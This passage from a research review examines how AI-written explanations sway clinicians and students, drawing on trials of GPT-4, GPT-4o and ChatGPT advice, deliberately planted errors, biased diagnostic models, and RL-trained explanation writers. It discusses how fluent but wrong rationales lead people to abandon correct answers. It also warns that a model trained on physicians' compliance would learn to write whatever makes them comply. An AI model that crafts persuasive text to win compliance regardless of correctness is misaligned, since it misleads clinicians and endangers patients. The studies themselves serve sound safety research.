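However, the groups did not receive the same advice, because GPT-4 wrote a new answer for each format, and asking it to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. When it listed five diagnoses, its top choice was right in 65% of cases, and the list included the right diagnosis in 80%. It was right in 75% of cases with the brief answer and in 80% with step-by-step reasoning, a difference of one case out of 20. If the brief and step-by-step answers were otherwise right on the same cases, that one case could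 account for at most 5 of the 7.2 points, and probably fewer, because some radiologists would have solved it without help.

In one of several attempts to remove this difference, Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases in which GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were equally good or equally bad in every format. Accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step text, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the brief answer. The step-by-step text no longer had a significant advantage, and the list, previously the weakest AI format, scored highest. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases. The researchers point out that matching also excludes the cases in which the AI's help mattered most. The high scores also suggest that GPT-4 was right about most of the remaining patients, so these cases offered little chance to catch its errors.

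The step-by-step text still had an advantage over the brief answer in a regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct (p = 0.016). The advantage fell just short of significance in a regression that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills (p = 0.081). These results are moderate evidence that the step-by-step format helped, but they don't establish how.

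The next table gives evidence about the mechanism. It shows the share of decisions in which radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, by whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
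| Step-by-step | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed almost the same share of wrong diagnoses with the step-by-step text (30.4%) as with the brief answer (30.6%), which gives no sign that the reasoning helped them catch mistakes. GPT-4 made only four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format, though, so the true rates could differ. Readers of the list did far worse, accepting 80% of the wrong diagnoses that came with wrong explanations. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. A system that ranked five doses by Q-value could have the same effect.

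The middle column is less consistent with careful checking. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, radiologists accepted it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. They may have recognized the diagnosis from the scan and ignored the argument, which would be good practice. A flawed rationale for a vasopressor dose might be harder to ignore, because there is seldom one right dose to recognize.

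GPT-4 working alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists. By the earlier formula for the effect of adherence, d·(a − h), anything that made the radiologists follow the model more often would have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them think. The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so asking them would not have shown which format went with the best results.

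The formula also applies to when doctors should see the advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little if they came later, so they expect explanations to work best early on. Xu and colleagues instead recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Both teams could be right about how people behave, because early advice influences doctors more, which is useful if the advice is better than the doctors' own judgment and harmful if it is worse.

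### The same drug advice with and without reasons

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the advice fixed. It also studies a treatment decision, which brings it closer to sepsis treatment. The trial recruited 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 patient descriptions and chose among five drugs for each patient, making 3,855 decisions in total. GPT-4o had recommended a drug for every patient and was right 73.4% of the time. Only some of the students saw its reasons.

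The students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely each was to be correct. They did so again after seeing the advice, and they earned more money the closer their answers were to the truth. The explanation raised accuracy, meaning the probability a student gave to the correct drug, by 6.3 points when GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when GPT-4o was wrong. Over all cases, the gain was about 3.3 points.

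Recording beliefs before and after the advice also made it possible to calculate how reliable each student seemed to think the AI was. Suppose a student gives a drug a 30% chance of being correct, and raises this to 85% when the AI recommends it. Someone who applied Bayes' rule, and assumed that the AI's mistakes fell evenly on the other four drugs, would make this change only if they thought the AI was right with probability μ, where

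μ / (1 − μ) = (0.85 / 0.15) × 0.70 / (4 × 0.30)

This gives μ ≈ 0.77. (Khanna and colleagues give about 85% for the same example, but their formula does not produce that figure.) Students who saw explanations behaved as if GPT-4o's accuracy were 88.2% in the cases where it was right and 79.2% in the cases where it was wrong, both above its real accuracy. The explanations raised the implied accuracy by only 4.3 points, so the students probably overrated the AI without them too.

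Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw GPT-4o's top two drugs with a probability for each. In one case, the patient had survived a heart attack and had very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate 30%, then wrote a paragraph that mentioned the strengths of both but favored atorvastatin. When GPT-4o was wrong, adding an explanation lowered students' scores by 6.6 points if the advice came with probabilities and by 3.1 points if it did not. Khanna and colleagues believe that the number creates some doubt and the paragraph then removes it. Printing the Q-values of two treatments above a rationale could backfire in the same way if the rationale argues only for the higher-valued one. But 70 to 30 is not a close call, and the experiment does not show how doctors would react to an honest warning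 that two doses are nearly tied.

The text mainly harmed students who knew a lot but were unsure of their answers. It added 3.6 points for them when the AI was right and took away 12.4 when it was wrong. For students who knew little but felt certain, it added 9.9 points when the AI was right and took away about 2.5 when it was wrong. At GPT-4o's accuracy, the first group would lose 0.7 points on average and the second would gain 6.6. These subgroups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain. The pattern makes sense, though, because a capable student who correctly sees that a case is difficult is open to argument, and can give up a good answer after reading a fluent argument for the wrong drug.

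Khanna and colleagues tested only students, although they often call them physicians and the paper's title refers to medical AI in general. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that qualified doctors can be influenced in a similar way. In that study, 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the right answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% of the time with one.

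A citation therefore gained 43 points in disagreements where the doctor was wrong and lost 57 in those where the model was wrong. It improves results overall only if the first kind outnumbers the second by at least 4 to 3. These figures may exaggerate the effect, because the physicians themselves judged whether each citation supported the answer, and those the model had already convinced may have been more likely to say it did.

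### Misleading explanations and beginners

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested the effect of text on people with much less training. They randomly assigned 111 medical students, none of whom had begun their main hospital placements, to three groups of 37. All answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no AI text, another had correct AI-written explanations, and the third had misleading ones, which the researchers had designed to draw a wrong conclusion from partly accurate premises. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the results:

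| Group | Right answers | Errors that fell on the targeted wrong option | Confidence (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | 25% | 1.42 |
| Correct explanations | 23% | 30% | 1.90 |
| Misleading explanations | 9% | 70% | 1.92 |

The misleading explanations more than halved the share of right answers, while the correct ones made no significant difference. Both kinds raised students' confidence by about the same amount. Students were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong with correct explanations, but not with misleading ones, so they lost a signal that might have prompted them to ask for help.

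Some of the misleading texts were far more effective than others. On the most persuasive items, 82% of students picked the option the text promoted, compared with 18% of students without a text. On the least persuasive items, 42% picked it, compared with 23% without a text.

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm such beginners more strongly and reliably than correct ones help them. The harm is clear, but the missing benefit is puzzling. Students given misleading texts chose the promoted answer about 64% of the time (91% of their answers were wrong, and 70% of those wrong answers were the promoted one). Students given correct texts chose the right answer 23% of the time. If both kinds of text had pointed equally clearly to an answer, it is hard to see why students would have followed only the false ones. The correct texts may have explained the medicine without pointing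 so clearly to an option, in which case the trial compares writing styles as well as true and false content.

The questions were also very hard for these students. If there were five options, guessing would have given 20%, and the group without AI scored 21%. Students who are guessing get most answers wrong, so they had the most to gain from good advice. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), an editorial on the trial, attributes the lack of benefit partly to the setting. The students worked without supervision and received finished answers, which gave them little reason to think the case through.

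Each student saw either only correct explanations or only incorrect ones, so students in the misleading group had no good explanations to compare with the bad ones. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect compared with a real system, which would produce both kinds. Because no group saw the AI's answer without an explanation, the trial can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer itself.

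### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between trials disappears when their comparisons match. Spitzer and colleagues' gain of 12.2 points and Teng and colleagues' loss of 12 both come from comparing AI text with no AI at all, so both include the effect of the answer itself. Two of the trials added text to advice that stayed the same, and their results are fairly similar. Among Xu and colleagues' lay people, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the advice was wrong. Among Khanna and colleagues' students, it raised accuracy by 6.3 points and lowered it by 4.9. The two trials differed in task (photographs of moles or prescriptions) and in whether the language model explained its own answer or another program's, but in both, the text made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. The text would improve overall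 accuracy if the advice was right more than 58% of the time in Xu and colleagues' trial and more than 44% in Khanna and colleagues'.

The remaining differences owe a good deal to how many right answers people had to lose. The figures for the four groups are far apart:

| People and task | Right without AI | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people judging moles (Xu and colleagues) | 69.7% | 83.3% |
| Physicians diagnosing skin diseases (Xu and colleagues) | 11.5% | about 79% |
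| Students choosing drugs (Khanna and colleagues) | 61.7% | 73.4% |
| Beginners answering exam questions (Teng and colleagues) | 21% | 0% or 100% |

The lay people look gullible and the physicians resistant partly because the lay people were usually right to begin with, while the physicians usually were not. The claim that expertise protects doctors is therefore less certain than the university summaries suggest. The comparison between physicians and medical students on the same photographs supports it, but the 46 physicians gave up most of their right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, and Khanna and colleagues' capable but unsure students lost more than anyone else in that trial.

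Specialists working in their own field may do better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations. The explanations did not come from a language model. The average gain was significant, but only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

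It also matters whether the program that explains the advice also produced it. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 reasoned before it settled on a diagnosis, which made its diagnoses slightly better, so part of the benefit may have come from better answers. A language model that explains an RL agent's dose can't improve the dose this way, because the agent has already chosen it. Xu and colleagues' results are the better guide to such a system, because GPT-4V explained decisions that a skin classifier had already made. Their prompt asked only for confident reasons, which, as the researchers acknowledge, probably made the text more persuasive than it needed to be. A developer could also ask for doubts, provided the model receives the classifier's confidence.

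*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested three ways of presenting AI advice in a randomized experiment. Each participant managed several complex cases, including one, chosen at random, without advice. Without advice, they picked the optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%), a figure that had been missing for doctors treating sepsis. Most participants were experienced lung specialists, and they took a median of 106 seconds per case.

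Such doctors start with nearly as many right decisions as wrong ones, so a persuasive but mistaken rationale could change more of their right decisions to wrong ones than it could for the physicians in the skin study. Whether a written explanation would help them on balance depends on how often the advice is right in the cases where they need it. The model behind this experiment gave good advice overall but did worse in complex cases, where a language model's rationale would probably be just as fluent as in easy ones.

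## How wrong advice persuades clinicians, and what reduces the effect

In the trials that gave the same advice with and without a written explanation, people followed wrong advice more often when it was explained. Those trials did not show whether the reasons or their wording persuaded people, or how to prevent this. Other experiments have given clinicians deliberately flawed advice to study how they respond to errors, and a few have tested ways to reduce its influence.

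### A biased model and its heat maps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would notice a biased model if its explanation exposed the bias. The study predates the use of language-model rationales in medical AI. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

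About half the participants also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions that influenced each prediction. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73.0%.

| Predictions from | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, a gain that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have undone more than half of the harm or none of it.

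This result is discouraging because the heat maps did point to the flaw. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map that highlights the collarbones and spine of a patient without pneumonia. The model was estimating age from features such as bone density, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas were outside the lungs, work out that the model was responding to age, and discount the prediction. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants did not know a model could be systematically biased, and that the researchers suggested text might explain a model better than images.

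A text explanation could have made the problem obvious, for example by stating that the model rated pneumonia likely mainly because the patient's bones looked old. But a language model given only the image and the label, as GPT-4V was in Xu and colleagues' skin study, would probably have described something in the lungs. That text would have been more convincing than the heat map and hidden the flaw.

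### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Teaching clinicians about AI is an obvious response to such results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

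Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from graded the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

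The loss on the cases with flawed advice was probably larger than the difference between these averages. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, they differed by about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the flawed advice may have lost even more.

Both groups had access to ChatGPT's written recommendations, so the comparison isolates the effect of the errors. The errors affected these physicians despite their 20 hours of training. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. It also didn't test whether a wrong diagnosis without reasons would have done as much damage as one with reasons, or whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

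### Right answers that people gave up

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models made on their own. They recruited 162 people online who reported medical training or clinical experience, and collected 939 responses to questions from the US medical licensing exam. For each question, participants gave an answer, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the eight models, 2.81% of responses changed from right to wrong.

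The chance of a change depended on whether the model was right:

| Participant's first answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then corrected | 36.4% | 17.4% |
| Right, then abandoned | 5.6% | 10.3% |

People who started with the right answer therefore usually kept it, even when the model was wrong. They were much harder to mislead than the 46 physicians described earlier, who gave up most of their right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. However, the participants reported their own training and earned about $12 an hour, so some may not have read the analyses closely.

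The 5.6% is more puzzling. In 19 responses, the participant and the model were both right, but the participant then switched to a wrong answer. The published rates imply about 28 right-to-wrong changes in all, so about two thirds followed a correct answer from the model. Checking whether the model's answer was right would not have flagged these cases.

Some of these people may have switched just because they reconsidered their answers. The study had no group that reconsidered without reading an analysis, so it can't show how many would have switched anyway. Some of the analyses may also have been unclear about which option they supported. For example, one question asked which of five viruses had caused an outbreak at a summer camp. The list of possible diagnoses in Llama 3.1 8B's analysis included sore throats and eye infections but none of the five viruses.

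### Wording or content

Cheng and colleagues suspect the wording, and they call the problem rhetorical misalignment. They define it by comparing two readers of the same text. An ideal reader extracts all the information, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The actual reader may be swayed by how the text puts things. Rhetorical misalignment is the difference between their expected payoffs:

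misalignment = R* − R

Here R* is the ideal reader's expected payoff and R is the actual reader's.

Suppose a drug is worth +10 if it works and −10 if it fails, and withholding it is worth 0. The information in a rationale implies a 40% chance that it will work. The ideal reader calculates 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, withholds the drug and gets 0. If confident wording leads a physician to believe the chance is 60%, she gives the drug expecting +2, but the true expected payoff is −2. The misalignment is 0 − (−2) = 2. If she would have withheld the drug without the rationale, she would have done better not to read it. (The full definition averages over all patients.)

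By this definition, a change from right to wrong does not always count as misalignment. GPT-5.1 was right on 86.7% of the questions it analyzed, and participants alone were right on 45.7%. Someone who knew this and had no strong reason to prefer their own answer would do well to adopt GPT-5.1's whenever the two differed, although this would sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The definition also counts every shortfall from ideal reading as misalignment, including mistakes a tired physician would make regardless of wording. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to give similar people the same information in different words.

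In the human study, each model wrote its own analysis, so the analyses differed in their facts and conclusions as well as their style. One analysis said that earwax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss in a patient who reported hearing well, and this sentence led the participant to give up a right answer. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, a tendency to give too much weight to possible harm. But the sentence also makes a medical claim that the patient's report does not support, so the participant may have been misled by the content.

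The participants' own accounts are also inconclusive. Cheng and colleagues found signs of authority bias, meaning deference to the AI as an expert source, in 58.9% of the explanations they could classify. But participants wrote these explanations after learning the correct answer, so hindsight may have shaped them. It also isn't necessarily a bias to defer to a source that is right more often than you are.

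A second experiment tried to hold the information fixed and vary only the wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro analyzed every question, and the researchers split its analyses into single claims and had language models rewrite them neutrally. The eight models then presented these claims in their own words to two simulated readers. DeepSeek-V3.1 simulated both, one instructed to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show common human biases. With GPT-5.1's text, the "rational" reader answered 92.3% of questions correctly and the "biased" reader 91.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B's text, they answered 80.1% and 74.0% correctly. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language alone can change decisions, mainly when smaller models write the text.

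The evidence for this is weak. If all eight texts had contained the same information, the rational reader should have done about equally well with each, but its accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 93.6%. The smaller models probably dropped or garbled some of the claims. In a separate check, wording also hardly affected the biased reader, which showed the targeted bias 91% of the time with neutral wording and 92% to 94% with wording meant to provoke it.

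Wording and content are also hard to separate in principle. One of the neutral rewrites changes "a perfect match for Gilbert Syndrome" to "consistent with Gilbert syndrome", which is calmer but also a weaker claim. Similarly, describing norepinephrine as "clearly indicated" differs in content from describing it as "slightly preferred", and if the Q-values are nearly tied, only the second is accurate. For a treatment rationale, checking that the stated strength of a recommendation matches the agent's numbers may be more practical than removing persuasive language in general.

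### A traffic light beside the advice

The group behind the trial with planted errors has since tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to evaluate six cases using ChatGPT-5.1's advice, with or without two additions. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. The first addition was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was a rating of each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a number and a colored traffic light.

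Physicians who saw both additions scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, and the true benefit could be very small. The gain is about half the loss in the earlier trial, but this comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The physicians saw both additions together, so the trial can't show which one helped, but the traffic light seems more likely. It varied from case to case, while the benchmark score was always the same and so couldn't help a physician identify which three recommendations to doubt. Because half of the recommendations contained errors, the score also probably overstated how reliable the advice was. Qazi and colleagues call the combination a behavioral nudge, but the light also gave physicians new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models.

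This second opinion may have been unusually good at catching errors in the trial because the researchers had inserted them, so other models could often detect them by solving the case correctly themselves. Other models are more likely to share an error that ChatGPT makes on its own. The light could then be green, which might make the wrong recommendation more persuasive to a physician than it would be alone.

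More of the red lights would also be false alarms where wrong recommendations are rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are correct. If only 5% are wrong, 30% of red lights are correct, and physicians might start to ignore them.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

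Developers could also train a language model to write explanations that lead to better decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, for a task outside medicine in which members of the public judged whether a person or an AI had written a short post. In that study, RL trained the model that writes the explanations, not an agent that chooses treatments.

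They first collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a post with a few hints, such as "Look for informal emotive language", but no verdict. With hints from untrained models, people were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than chance. Shu and colleagues then trained a simulator to predict how people would judge a given post with given hints. Finally, they trained the language model Qwen 3.6 to write new hints, using the reward

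reward = max(1 + ln q, −5)

where q is the simulator's estimate of the probability that a reader will make the correct judgment. If q is 0.9, the reward is 0.89. If q is 0.5, it is 0.31, and if q is 0.1, it is −1.30, so hints that mislead most readers cost a lot. A separate penalty discouraged long text.

In a randomized experiment with 693 people, those who saw the trained hints were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. Three other training methods did worse:

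- The best of them, at 55.1%, used the same procedure but replaced the volunteers' judgments with a language model's. Real people evidently respond differently from a model that imitates them, which is another reason for caution about Cheng and colleagues' simulated readers.
- Training on which hints an AI judge preferred gave 51.0%, so text that a judge prefers need not improve decisions.
- Rewarding Qwen for its own correct verdicts also did worse than training on people's judgments.

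None of the four groups worked without hints, so the experiment does not measure the benefit over no explanation.

The reward favors correct decisions over mere persuasion, since a hint that convinces people of the wrong answer lowers it. Persuasion can still earn a high reward if the language model is usually right. Qwen does not receive the correct answer when it writes a hint, but it can guess the answer and imply it without stating it. For example, Shu and colleagues note that pointing out "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests an AI author, while pointing out informal language suggests a human one.

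A rough calculation shows that this could account for the result even if people became no better at judging the posts. Qwen was right 76.4% of the time when acting as a reader. If the trained hints implied Qwen's guess, and people adopted it in half of the cases and otherwise judged as well as before, their accuracy would be 0.5 × 76.4 + 0.5 × 51.3, or about 64%, almost exactly what Shu and colleagues found. The researchers could test this by comparing people's results on posts that Qwen classifies correctly and posts it misclassifies. If people did worse than before on the posts Qwen misclassifies, the training had mainly made the hints more persuasive.

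The method also needs the correct answer to every training case, which nobody knows for most sepsis doses. A developer might use the agent's own recommendation instead, but the reward would then depend on how likely the physician is to follow the agent, so the language model would learn to write whatever makes physicians comply. Training only on doses that experts agree are unsafe or clearly right would avoid this, but might not help with less obvious errors.

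### Explaining only some of the advice

Another option is to withhold an explanation when it is likely to do harm. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, a draft on the trial with 257 medical students described earlier, Khanna, Wang and colleagues estimate that showing explanations only when the AI is confident enough, or only to less skilled users, would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing them. They calculated this from the trial's results, and no students worked under such a rule. The draft's figures for the effect of explanations are also inconsistent.

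The rule works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Explanations in this trial helped on balance whenever the advice was right more than 44% of the time, so a threshold would help only if it picked out a group of cases where the AI was wrong more often than right.

Withholding the explanation would also leave most of the harm. Khanna and colleagues separately analyzed cases where a student's first answer was right and GPT-4o's was wrong. Before seeing the advice, these students gave the right answer a probability of about 80%. That fell to 36% after they saw the advice alone and 21% when it came with an explanation. The wrong answer alone lowered the probability by about 44 points, and the explanation lowered it by a further 14. If a system can detect that its advice is doubtful, flagging or withholding the advice would do more good than withholding only the explanation.

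### Doses whose errors nobody can see

Some of these remedies would work differently at the bedside, where nobody can label an RL agent's dose right or wrong. A sepsis agent has no benchmark score like ChatGPT's, and its Q-values can't simply replace a confidence score, because a large gap between two treatments' Q-values may result from the same faulty records that made the recommendation wrong.

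A traffic light from three language models could still work, but it would mostly measure how closely the dose follows textbooks and usual practice. The light might often be amber or red for the agent that recommended vasopressin far more often than clinicians gave it. That would be a useful warning if physicians understood it to mean "unusual" rather than "wrong". Reporting how often clinicians gave the recommended dose to similar patients would serve the same purpose, without needing a language model or a set of correct answers.

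The system could also report how much evidence supports a dose. If only six recorded patients in the same state received it, or if networks trained on the same records disagree about its Q-value, the physician has reason to be cautious. Pei and colleagues' system already measures such disagreement but leaves it out of the rationale. These measures can show that a dose is poorly supported, but not whether it is wrong.

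Some general safeguards don't require known errors either. Physicians can choose a dose before they see the agent's recommendation, although the trials that varied the order found no clear gain in accuracy. Atomic fact-checking can catch a false statement in the rationale, but the reasons given for a bad dose may all be true.

The counterfactual test may be more useful here because it can expose a hidden fault in a form a physician can check. If a false blood pressure reading from a kinked line led the agent to recommend norepinephrine, the system could report that the agent would not start the drug at a pressure of 65. The report should probably say this in plain words, since many clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did not draw the right conclusion from a heat map over the wrong part of an X-ray. No study has yet tested such a message with clinicians treating sepsis.

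It would also work only for faults in the patient's current data. If an agent favors a dose because the patients who got it in the old records happened to be less sick, every reading may be correct and the networks may agree. The dose may also be common practice, and then none of these warnings would appear.
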